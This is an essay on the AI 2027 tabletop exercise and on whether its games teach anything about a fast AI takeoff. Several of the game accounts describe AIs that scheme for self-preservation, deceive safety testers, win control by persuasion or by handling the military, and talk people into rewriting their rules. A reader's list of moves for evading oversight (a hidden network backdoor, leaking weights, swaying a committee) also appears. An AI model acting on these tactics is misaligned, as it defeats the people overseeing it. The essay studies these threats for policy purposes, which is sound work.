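# The AI 2027 tabletop exercise and whether it is useful

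## How the exercise works

In the AI 2027 tabletop exercise, 8 to 14 people role-play the arrival of AI that outperforms human experts. Players represent those who would influence events, including the US President, China and the head of an AI company, and one plays the AI itself. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI, designed the exercise and runs it for groups that ask.

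A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people play the parties to an imagined crisis and a facilitator decides what follows from their choices. For example, a player who wants to sabotage a data centre announces it, and the facilitator describes the consequences. Players and organisers also call the exercise a "wargame" or "TTX", and one complete run is a "game". According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, most games end with somebody building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

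### The AI Futures Project and its scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, used to work on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years of AI in the form of a story. He founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*. His colleagues include Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen, who earlier founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, who forecasts the supply and use of AI chips. Jonas Vollmer handles operations and has helped to run the exercises. The group has since moved into policy. Its follow-up to *AI 2027*, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends a way to delay superintelligence. Kokotajlo discussed it on a podcast listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* reported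 the group's call for a deal between the major powers, including a verified slowdown by the United States and China.

The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 3 April 2025 and tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research. China steals one of these systems in February 2027, and OpenBrain has a better one within weeks. By autumn its newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals other than those its developers intended. A whistleblower leaks the evidence in October, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending they carry on, and the resulting superintelligence outfoxes world leaders and destroys humanity (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). In the "slowdown"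 ending humans stay in control. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, as the course that seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the branching point and asked what would most likely have kept humans in charge. They don't recommend either ending as a plan.

AI 2027 explains in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The Irish Examiner reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had since pushed back his forecasts of when AI will reach given levels of ability.

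### The opening position

A game begins in April 2027 in the scenario's timeline. A US company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of AI research better and faster than the best human engineers. China is close behind and has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. Research is speeding up on both sides.

The crisis is well under way before the players make any decisions. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* site, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, its superhuman coder, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer working at 30 times normal speed. This only quadruples the pace at which the company improves its algorithms, because coding is one of several bottlenecks. Agent-3 is still weak at "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running, and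 OpenBrain keeps its human engineers to manage the copies. China has much less computing power, about 12% of the world's AI-relevant total in mid-2026, and has been concentrating it at one heavily secured site. The United States has already responded to the theft with cyberattacks, which did little damage, and both countries have moved military forces around Taiwan.

In the story, China steals Agent-2, the predecessor of the superhuman coder. Going by the organisers' short description, China seems to have the superhuman coder itself in the exercise, which would put it closer to the American company than it is in the story.

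Players take over the scenario in April 2027 because the organisers consider it the last point that comes anywhere near a robust prediction. The organisers think governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before some company has automated the work of a research engineer. They also think any company's security is unlikely to be good enough to keep China out soon, and they see the race between developers tightening. After April 2027, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves.

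### The players and their parts

Accounts of two games suggest that a player's part can be one person, a company or a whole alliance, and that the parts carry very different amounts of power. In June 2025 the AI researcher Steven Adler described one game in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. About a dozen people were at the table. Adler played the AI, others played the President and the White House Chief of Staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. In an earlier version, in November 2024, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz played OpenAI, which he took to mean its chief executive, Sam Altman. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI 92 behind the curve*, recalls a running joke in which the player for "NATO and US Allies" kept pointing out how irrelevant the allies had made themselves.

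Players pursue their character's aims and draw on their own knowledge of the field. In Adler's game, players had experience in areas such as AI and national security. Playing a character can mean setting aside one's own views. Mowshowitz, who worries a good deal about AI safety, gave it only limited attention when playing Altman because he thought Altman would do the same. A game's realism therefore depends heavily on how well the players understand their characters.

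The AI role is unlike the others because no human can plan like a superintelligence. Adler admits that his schemes were probably all worse than what a real one would devise. The AI also becomes more capable every round, including at training its own successors.

### The alignment roll

Before the AI player can start scheming, the alignment roll determines the AI's goals, using dice or some other random draw. Adler's roll went badly for humanity. His AI was not malicious, but he had to choose its survival whenever that conflicted with the good of humanity. In Mowshowitz's game, the roll went about as well as it could, and the AIs cared about something like true morality. He credits the good ending to that roll and thinks the same play with misaligned AIs would have ended badly.

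As a story, *AI 2027* has to follow one course of events. It describes in detail how Agent-4 comes to scheme against its makers, while acknowledging great uncertainty about what goals early systems of this kind would have. The exercise instead uses dice to settle what the AI's goals are. Adler explains that the organisers, like many researchers, believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so whether the first powerful ones share human values may be a matter of luck.

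### Rounds, bargaining and rulings

Play then proceeds in rounds. In Adler's game, each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, with AI abilities rising at the pace forecast in the scenario. Only six months pass in the scenario between the superhuman coder and the October decision about Agent-4, so if a round covers two or three months, players reach the equivalent point after two or three rounds, or little more than an hour.

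Within a round, players act as their characters would, and much of that is bargaining. They make offers, ask for help and try to get one another's attention, which can be hard. In Mowshowitz's game, OpenAI tried to raise its worries about alignment with the President, but the player in that role was busy with geopolitics and did not respond. Mowshowitz found this enjoyably realistic. A written forecast would be unlikely to produce such a moment, because nobody planned it.

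Dice also settle outcomes that are in doubt. In the same game, the American companies had merged their efforts into one national project, and a struggle broke out over who would run it. Altman lost the roll, and Mowshowitz spent the rest of the game as Elon Musk.

The facilitator, who runs the game, decides what most other actions achieve. Players may try anything their characters could plausibly try, so no list of rules can cover every case, and the facilitator must judge on the spot whether a cyberattack succeeds or a treaty holds. These rulings give the facilitator a large influence on the result, though no player's character sheet mentions it. A participant in one of the group's games, commenting under *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a post about a different AI game, found the reliance on quick rulings frustrating. The commenter wanted a faithful response to players' more inventive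 strategies but felt that the facilitator had too little time to provide one.

In broad terms, the organisers set the opening position and the speed at which AI improves if nobody interferes. Chance determines the AI's goals and the result of some contests. The players decide how companies, governments and the AI use their power, and they can also interfere with the technology. Mowshowitz's game ended with a pause in AI development, though he doubted that the pause was rigid enough to work. The organisers' assumptions still matter, because he noticed that much depended on when particular abilities appeared, especially superhuman persuasion.

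Written rules are scarce. In 2025 the organisers advertised for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*. They hoped that millions of people would eventually play an online version, with language models taking the other parts so that it needed no facilitator. One reader interested in the job asked for a write-up of the exercise and said the public summary contained very little about its mechanics. Outsiders have nevertheless learned to run it. *AGI animals wargame* (Sentient Futures, 2025) describes how Sentient Futures, which works on the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, ran the exercise once unchanged and then adapted it, with early guidance from the AI Futures Project. Its September 2025 version had 19 players, four rounds and a three-hour limit, and included parts for the media, funders and food companies.

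The AI Futures Project advertises the exercise as four hours long, but the commenter who complained about quick rulings remembered a game of more than six. A game could easily run over with a dozen people negotiating at once, so a group that books an afternoon should probably keep the evening free too.

### Who has played, and how often

Past players include congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers at three leading AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). Their employers or real-world counterparts appear in the game. The AI Futures Project's page does not break down the total number of players by profession, so the share who work in government is unclear.

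The organisers give different figures for the number of exercises. On their *About Us* page, they write that "more than a dozen" informed the scenario, and further down they give a total of over 30. The page is undated but probably dates from around spring 2025, since it describes *AI 2027* as the group's first major release. On the scenario's own site, which went up in April 2025 and which the authors have since amended, the number of exercises behind the scenario is about 25.

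The two larger figures are consistent if about 25 games came before publication and the total of over 30 includsome that came after. "More than a dozen" is harder to reconcile with them, since it also refers to games that fed into the scenario. It may be an outdated count or just a loose one. The figure of 25 seems more likely, because the organisers say that hundreds of different people took part in those "more than a dozen" exercises. Thirteen games with 14 players each would seat only 182, while 25 games of the usual size would seat between 200 and 350. The group has kept running games, so the total is probably well above 30 by now.

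The exercise also predates the scenario it is named after. Mowshowitz played at a conference in November 2024, five months before *AI 2027* came out. In that version, the takeoff began in 2026, meaning that AI started to speed up AI research and capabilities climbed quickly towards superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors were drafting the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they scrapped whole drafts and started again. The games gave them other people's answers to the same question. The AI Futures Project says the exercises and the research for the scenario forced its writers to be much more concrete than people usually are in such discussions. After the scenario came out in April 2025, the organisers took the opening position of later games from it, so new players started from a world that earlier players had helped to shape.

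## What organisers and players say they learned

The AI Futures Project, which organises the exercise, says it helps its members think about how the arrival of human-level AI might go, and that many participants have found it helpful too. The organisation gives no figures for this and doesn't claim in that description that the games predict anything.

They do describe in general terms how games turn out. Most games reach superintelligence, and all include cyberattacks. The cyberattacks are not very surprising, since play begins just after China has stolen an AI. Some games include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated into a third world war. In some, the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company ends up with the power. The variety is more interesting, because the groups started from much the same position and reached very different outcomes.

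Another common ending is a dictatorship. On the day *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo discussed the games with the former poker champion Liv Boeree on The Win-Win Podcast. The listed topics for the episode, *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), include why so many games end with one person taking over the world. In a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argued that a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, because they are of little use in domestic politics. Superintelligence, he said, would be extremely effective at everything, including internal power struggles. On that view, whoever commands the AI when it pulls ahead may not need anyone else's consent. The players in Mowshowitz's game who fought over the merged American project were competing for that position.

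### Two games at The Curve

Mowshowitz played at The Curve, a November 2024 conference in Berkeley meant to bring together people with different views of AI's dangers. Two groups played there. In Mowshowitz's group, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit played the AIs. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, the podcast host Nathan Labenz described a game at the same conference in which someone else played the AIs, so Labenz must have been in the other group.

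In Mowshowitz's game, the humans handed their decisions over to the AIs without Kulveit having to manipulate them. Mowshowitz attributes this to competition. Companies and governments expect to lose to rivals that delegate to AIs unless they do the same, so the AIs need only appear helpful and aligned. At some point people decide to trust the AIs and accept that everyone is finished if the AIs turn out to be misaligned. The only way out he could see was for everyone to agree to hold back. Mowshowitz knew about the pressure to delegate before he played, but found it stronger than he had realised.

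Mowshowitz also came away more concerned about losing from a winning position. He thought the humans could still have ruined the outcome even with the lucky alignment roll. The more often someone expects events to turn out well if nobody blunders, the more this should worry them. Someone who expects the first powerful AIs to be benevolent should put a lot of effort into avoiding blunders, while someone who expects them to be misaligned has more reason to look for a way to turn the situation around or, failing that, to halt.

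The players in Labenz's game nearly wasted it. Labenz played the AI companies' safety teams, the public and the press. He recalls the game starting in early 2027, a year later than Mowshowitz does, with an AI that could do the work of an ordinary office employee. By the end of the year, AIs would be more powerful than humans. Only the AI player knew the result of the alignment roll.

The safety teams could run tests and question the AI. It passed every test, though nobody could explain some of its behaviour in the transcripts. Labenz thought the AI might be deceiving its testers, and with so little time he couldn't think of an experiment that would justify continuing to superintelligence. He demanded speed limits from the player running OpenAI and threatened to blow the whistle if he didn't get them. The player refused, arguing that China would win.

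Labenz then split his character in two. Some of the safety staff left and went to Congress, while others stayed because the tests were passing. Congress formed a committee that did little. The public responded with mass protests and then bombings of data centres, which had no real effect on the companies either. Labenz acknowledged that he was improvising the public's reaction. OpenAI's refusal is better evidence, since it came from another player who had to consider both a demand and a rival.

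Meanwhile China was slightly behind, had fewer chips, and could see that it would soon have no options left, so it went to war over Taiwan. For major events in this game, the players estimated the chances of each outcome, and the average of their guesses set the odds for a dice roll. They gave the United States only about an even chance of winning, despite its better AI. Ships sank and chip factories went offline. The AI then offered to win the war if it were given control of the military, and the president, seeing no alternative, agreed. The AI soon made clear that China would lose if the fighting continued. China still had its nuclear weapons but chose a face-saving peace. At the end, the AI player revealed that the AI had been fairly benign all along.

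Labenz was still worried after the game's happy ending. A few days later, he told the journalist Robert Wright that it was extremely risky to try to build such a lead in AI that China would have to accept American terms, an idea popular among American AI leaders. He feared that all of humanity would lose by it. One game can't show that the strategy leads to war, but it does show how it might, because China had less to gain from waiting as the United States came closer to a decisive lead.

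The president's decision also supports Mowshowitz's point about delegation. When the president gave the AI control of the military, nobody else at the table knew what the AI wanted. An AI planning to seize power could have made the same offer and would presumably have got the same answer. The two groups reached much the same handover by different routes, but they were playing the same exercise at the same conference and probably shared many ideas about AI.

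Mowshowitz was curious how people with national security experience would play. Someone had told him that the one time such a group tried the exercise, it went rather hopefully in key ways. This is a second-hand remark about a single game, without details, and Mowshowitz wanted to see whether it would happen again. If it did, some of the gloom in other games would come from who was playing.

### Later games

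Adler hoped that his group would reach a peaceful ending, and thought the players could learn something even if it didn't. He valued playing a self-preserving AI because it showed him what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned one. This lesson differs from Labenz's. People who work on AI safety spend much of their time imagining what a misaligned AI might do, but they rarely have to choose its next move while other players try to stop them.

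The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa had played two games by early 2026, and the organisers had changed the premise for each. In the first, the US government was far more worried about AI and far more competent than Kwa expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government had those qualities and found both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily.

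Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can go back to racing, which it will probably win at some risk of an AI takeover. China would rather have almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first game China tried to promote a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of the United States to support it. A cautious China is in a much weaker position. Even if it leads on safety and puts everything it has into catching up on computing power, it may have nothing to offer an American government and company that don't care about the risk.

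Kokotajlo disagreed in part, saying that China could have played more aggressively, though the game began only about nine months before superintelligence and left it little time. The alignment roll also complicates the comparison. In "Optimal China" it produced an AI that sought power within certain ethical limits. With a more benevolent AI, the same diplomatic failure might have done much less harm. So the two games give good reason to think an American proposal would be easier to turn into a treaty than a Chinese one, but they don't establish how likely either would be to work.

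Kwa took several other lessons from the second game:

- An AI can in effect take over the world by persuasion fairly early, before its persuasive abilities are superhuman. Anyone who wants to stay relevant needs AI advisers by then, and the AIs can exploit any conflict between humans. They can also talk people into rewriting the rules that AIs have to follow. Kwa wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the games.
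- The American companies' safety tests missed the AI's misalignment because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Kwa knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, and wasn't sure what to do about that.
- Physical control of the computers can decide a power struggle. The players used OpenAI's published rules for its models as a guide to the AI's behaviour, so the AI put principles such as human rights first and its system prompt second. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a model. When a struggle broke out inside an American company, it mattered a great deal who could write those instructions.
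- Destroying data centres makes Taiwan more important. Missile strikes in the game removed much of the world's stock of computing power, so a month of Taiwan's chip production suddenly made up a larger share of the total.

The point about safety tests is probably the most useful of these, because anyone can check whether good tests for power-seeking exist, whether or not the game is realistic. The point about persuasion is harder to use, because players can't learn from a game when AIs will become that persuasive.

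Sentient Futures used its *AGI animals wargame*, played in Warsaw, to explore whether the animal movement's strategies would survive rapid progress in AI. The scenario began in January 2029, with China promoting an AI-run system for farming caged chickens at home and in Africa. Advocates campaigned against the system in several African regions, but consumers cared more about price and availability. At a major AI company, vegan employees went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked until American companies developed human-level AI, which made the employees replaceable. The US government then ordered the company to fire them.

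The players concluded that public pressure and other conventional tactics had no time to take effect. One of them thought the animal organisations had been badly underprepared and that such games would be more useful once the movement had proper strategies to test. The organisers said the game was not a prediction, and that next time they would make players spend more of their actions on animals because the race between the United States and China had taken up so much of the game.

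That race came to dominate every run Sentient Futures held, and the two countries were moving towards war by the end. Conflict between them also arose in Labenz's game and is the most common theme in the published accounts, though Kwa's first game produced a successful pause. These accounts cover only a handful of the games, and people who found the exercise worthwhile are more likely to write about it than people who didn't.

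### From games to plans

In October 2025 the organisers gave a more general reason to think that working through imagined events improves people's judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which is mainly about written scenarios, proposes testing a policy by writing down a plausible course of events in which the policy makes the world better. The organisers think many proposals fail this test because their supporters have never had to say what happens next. For example, supporters of "Beat China" rarely explain what a country that wins the race to human-level AI should do with the year it might have before its rival catches up.

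Another example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. Such a law might prevent some risky products early on, but it wouldn't help OpenBrain decide what to do about Agent-4 when stopping would give the lead to a Chinese competitor only two months behind. The organisers accept that a supporter of the law could be worried about other dangers or see it as one part of a larger package, but say that a scenario at least makes this disagreement explicit.

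A third kind of mistake is to assume that somebody will ignore their own interests. A treaty, for example, may look sound until one remembers that both signatories would look for ways to break it. The organisers therefore ask whether the world in a scenario is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already taken the actions that serve them best, given what everyone else is doing. A lone writer checking for this has to remember every party's interests at once. The organisers say in a footnote that the tabletop exercise is useful partly because each player pursues the goals of one character, which produces scenarios that are roughly in equilibrium.

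The games described in public only partly support this. OpenAI's refusal to slow down in Labenz's game is a self-interested move that a hopeful writer might leave out. But Kokotajlo's complaint about "Optimal China" was that China had missed better moves, and in Mowshowitz's game the President was too busy to hear OpenAI's worries about alignment. Players with half an hour to act will overlook things. Real leaders do too, so this can be realistic, and a reader commenting on the organisers' argument objected that President Trump's decisions often seem to follow ego or whim rather than anybody's interests. Still, sharper players may reach a different outcome if they replay the same game.

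The organisers acknowledge that thinking in scenarios has several drawbacks. The biggest may be anchoring, or becoming too attached to one version of the future. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, and writing a detailed story makes it easy to imagine. Acting it out for an afternoon could well have the same effect. The organisers recommend writing many scenarios with different starting points, and they treat their test as a minimum standard. They compare it to asking a builder for blueprints, which can expose a bad plan but aren't enough to win the contract.

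The organisers had already improved their own next plan by writing it out as a scenario. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either built a superhuman coder. While writing, they realised that a robust agreement would need ways to check that each side was complying, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and changed their real policy priorities to match. This is the clearest case of the organisers changing their minds by working through a scenario, though they were writing one rather than playing a game.

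The AI Futures Project published the finished plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story assumes America is wise and far-sighted, while its rivals must behave believably and will obstruct it when that suits them.

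Kwa's first game had almost the same premise as Plan A, and he played it months before the plan came out, so the organisers were trying out something close to the plan while they were still working on it. This probably influenced them, but their announcement doesn't mention games, and no particular feature of the plan can be traced to one. They are less optimistic than the easy victory in Kwa's game might suggest. They put the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even then the risk of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%.

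The organisers would like other people's plans to go through the same process. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post published the next day, lists several candidates, including an indefinite halt to frontier AI, arms-control treaties for AI chips, and a single international project to develop the most advanced systems. Nobody had publicly worked through any of these in comparable depth, and the post's author thought that a plan that had never been gamed out was more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions.

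## The objection that the exercise assumes its conclusions

The fact that most games end in superintelligence is weak evidence that it is coming. The players take over after a company has built a superhuman coder, and AI then improves at the pace of *AI 2027* unless somebody stops it. Kwa estimated that play began about nine months before superintelligence, which is three or four rounds at two or three months a round. Players who do nothing unusual will therefore reach superintelligence within the afternoon. To avoid it, rival companies and governments have about two hours of play to agree on a pause and make it hold. Superintelligence is thus close to being an assumption of the exercise, as are the race and the shortage of time that come with it. A player who leaves convinced that AI is about to transform the world may only have heard a dozen people repeat the organisers' forecast.

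The objection goes slightly too far. Superintelligence is the default outcome, but players can slow AI down and sometimes do. Mowshowitz's game ended in a pause, and so did Kwa's first, though in Kwa's game the organisers had supplied an unusually worried and competent American government.

Public criticism has mostly addressed the scenario rather than the exercise. The closest match to this objection appeared in an online discussion of AI wargames in general, where one reader doubted that anything so speculative could produce useful results. The person proposing such a game largely agreed, since a military wargame teaches its players an established model of war and nobody has a comparable model of the arrival of superhuman AI. The proposer expected the game to make conversations quicker and clearer, not to produce predictions.

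Some criticisms of the scenario apply to the exercise more than others. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* argues that a superhuman coder in March 2027 depends on overly aggressive assumptions. This objection to the date barely affects the exercise, since a game that opened in 2031 could run in much the same way. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a mostly admiring post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, makes a criticism that matters more for the exercise. It describes the scenario's course as unrealistically smooth, because surprises can slow progress down more than they can speed it up. Players and dice give the exercise plenty of political surprises, but the technology still arrives on schedule unless a player interferes with it.

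### Speed and the late start

The organisers don't all believe in the speed they use. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, which would leave about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. The group also disagrees about what happens once AI can do all the coding. In its model, the length of the takeoff depends most on how quickly AIs acquire research taste. Lifland wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that replacing Kokotajlo's estimate of this with his own would stretch the step from automated coding to superintelligence from one year to 1.75. Nine extra months would double the time that the players in Kwa's game had and change which moves are worth making. For example, a reader of Kwa's account thought that the loss of Taiwan would matter in all but the fastest takeoffs, presumably because a cut in the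 supply of chips takes time to have an effect.

The organisers do have an argument for a fast takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to hold back AI research, however clever the AIs become. The organisers answer that smarter researchers get more out of the same computers, and that about half of the growth in AI since 2020 has come from better algorithms. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't show how much. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the group began to include the time it takes to retrain an AI with each improved method, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model.

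The estimates for later stages are looser still. Soon after the scenario came out, Kokotajlo explained to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast about AI, how the group had estimated the speed at which superintelligence could transform industry. They looked at how quickly factories switched to military production in the Second World War, and guessed that superintelligent managers might do it about five times faster.

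The organisers could address this objection by adding a roll for takeoff speed. They don't know what goals the AI will have, so they leave that to chance with the alignment roll. They don't know how fast the takeoff will be either, but the games run at the scenario's pace. Rolling for speed would let players see which of their lessons still apply in a slower takeoff.

Starting in April 2027 also narrows the game, because by then it is too late for any plan that needs years of preparation. *Plan A* relies on inspection technology that doesn't exist yet, and players who start in April 2027 can't have spent the previous two years building it. An earlier start would give players more time, but the guesswork would cover a longer period.

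"Optimal China" shows how hard it can be to tell a bad strategy from a late start. Kokotajlo said he would like to try the premise again, with China pressing for a deal early. A win for China would probably mean that Kwa's group had missed the right moves. But if China lost again, the late start might still be the reason, and the only way to find out would be to play a game that starts earlier.

### What the dice decide

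An invented example shows how much the alignment roll can affect the results. Suppose that 90% of games end badly when the roll makes the AI misaligned, and 30% when it makes the AI aligned. If two thirds of rolls come out misaligned, 70% of all games end badly (two thirds of 90% is 60%, and one third of 30% is 10%). If the organisers change the odds so that only one third come out misaligned, 50% end badly, even though the players do nothing differently.

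So we could learn little about the real world from an overall rate of bad endings unless the odds on the dice were right, and nobody knows what they should be. The separate rates of 90% and 30% are more useful because they don't depend on those odds. The 30% in this example is more interesting because it measures how often people lose with a well-meaning AI on their side, which is the danger that worried Mowshowitz after his game.

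The organisers' public description doesn't give the odds or the endings for each kind of roll. Even if it did, there would be few games to compare. If 15 of 30 games had an aligned AI, 30% of those would be four or five games, and one different ruling could change the rate by about seven percentage points. Unlike the example, the real roll also covers a range of possible goals that, as Kwa describes it, includes mixtures of aligned and misaligned ones, so somebody would first have to decide which endings count as bad.

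Leaving the AI's goals to chance still seems better than having the organisers choose them, since their choice would determine much of the outcome. And some events in a game hardly depend on the roll, such as the president's decision in Labenz's game to hand the military to an AI whose goals were hidden.

### Persuasion, factions and rulings

Kwa doubted that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in the games. The blog Second Thoughts offers some support for this, quoting one of the scenario's authors as acknowledging that AI propaganda has been less effective than people feared. But producing propaganda for the public differs from advising a president all day, and the advisers were what mattered in Kwa's game. Kwa still thought developers should take particular care that an AI doesn't gain undue influence over its users, because it might follow its written rules and still be highly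 persuasive.

Some lessons depend on the persuasion assumption much more than others. An early takeover by persuasion, as in Kwa's game, requires highly persuasive AIs, but the pressure to delegate in Mowshowitz's game came from fear of rivals, so it could arise with much less persuasive ones.

Another reader of Kwa's account objected that the games have too few AIs with separate goals. Copies of the same model can pursue different aims if their operators give them different instructions, so this reader expects thousands or millions of separate AIs of equal intelligence, and a tabletop game has room for only a few. One of the organisers replied that the number of factions matters less than how much computing power each one has. In Kwa's game, the AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same instructions. They made up 20% of the world's AI population at first and a little over half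 at one point. The five largest factions controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. Members of the public also had frontier AIs during one phase, but this made little difference to the outcome.

This is a reasonable defence of the simplification, given the scenario. But it also assumes that a few companies hold most of the computing power and keep their best models to themselves for part of the game. The players thought the public's AIs could have mattered more if there had been a pause. The reader wanted a more decentralised game, and the organiser encouraged them to design one.

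The facilitator's rulings can bring in assumptions that nobody has written down. A facilitator has only a moment to judge each move, and one who finds the scenario plausible will probably also find moves plausible when they lead back towards it. Averaging the players' estimates, as Labenz's group did, takes the decision away from one person, but it won't help much if everyone at the table has read *AI 2027*. Outsiders have run the exercise, so a facilitator who doubts the scenario could run it too. Comparing the endings would give some idea of how much the rulings matter.

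The player who complained about quick rulings had also tried a different AI wargame that took an hour and a half, while this one took more than six hours. They thought they had perhaps learned about as much from the short game. That is one person's tentative impression, and they may have got more out of the short game because they already knew the long one. Still, if other players feel the same, much of the extra detail in the long exercise isn't worth the time it takes.

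### If progress is fast

The main reply to the charge of circularity is that the exercise assumes fast progress on purpose. Adler writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that the aim is to learn to understand and navigate rapid AI development "if it does happen". Players work out what to do in that case without having to decide how likely it is.

This answer is good enough for many of the lessons that players report. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is decades away can still accept that today's safety tests might miss a power-seeking AI, or that an American treaty proposal would carry more weight than a Chinese one. These claims may be wrong for other reasons, but it isn't a mistake to assume a fast takeoff in order to study one.

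Deciding how to act on the lessons is harder, because it depends on how likely a fast takeoff is. The players in Sentient Futures' game concluded that public pressure had no time to work. That may be right if the world changes within a year or two. But if the change takes twenty years, an animal charity that had given up campaigning would have made a serious mistake, and it can't learn from the game which timeline to expect.

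The organisers use the games for more than preparation. The AI Futures Project drew on earlier games for *AI 2027*, a scenario meant above all to be accurate, and later games start from that scenario. The process is only partly circular, because the group's forecasts of how fast AI will advance rest on separate research, including independent forecasts from the company FutureSearch, and the games could still suggest how people might react. But the players were reacting to a speed the organisers had chosen. If a later game turns out much like the scenario, that adds little support for either the game or the scenario.

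One exchange about the scenario shows how easily the two uses are confused. A reader asked why Agent-4 does so little in the slowdown ending while humans decide whether to restrict it. It could have planted a hidden way back into the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights, or tried to sway the committee. One of the organisers called this the best objection so far, and added that none of these things had happened in their wargames, though perhaps only because the players lacked imagination. That caveat matters more than the observation itself, because a move that no human player thought of may still be obvious to a superintelligence.

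### The premises in late 2026

Estimates of how likely a fast takeoff is have to rest on evidence from outside the games, and the organisers' own forecasts have moved a good deal this year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. In July, his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

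He has since moved closer to the original scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reports that all of the group's forecasters, including Kokotajlo, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

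The evidence that changed their minds came from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

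Lifland and colleagues take the report to mean that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Earlier estimates had put reality behind the scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the group's estimate was 70 to 90%. Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's contribution to AI research, arguably the most important part of the forecast, was only 17% of what the group had predicted. A jump from 17% to five months ahead in less than a year may be partly real, but it also shows how hard this contribution is to measure.

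In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term there covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such AI could help a lot without doubling the pace of progress. The pace of progress the exercise assumes looks more plausible than it did a year ago, mainly because of the evidence from Anthropic. But the games act out what happens after a superhuman coder arrives, which nobody has yet seen.

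Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. He warns equally against plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if the crucial events come later. A group that prepares only by playing this exercise risks making the second kind of plan.

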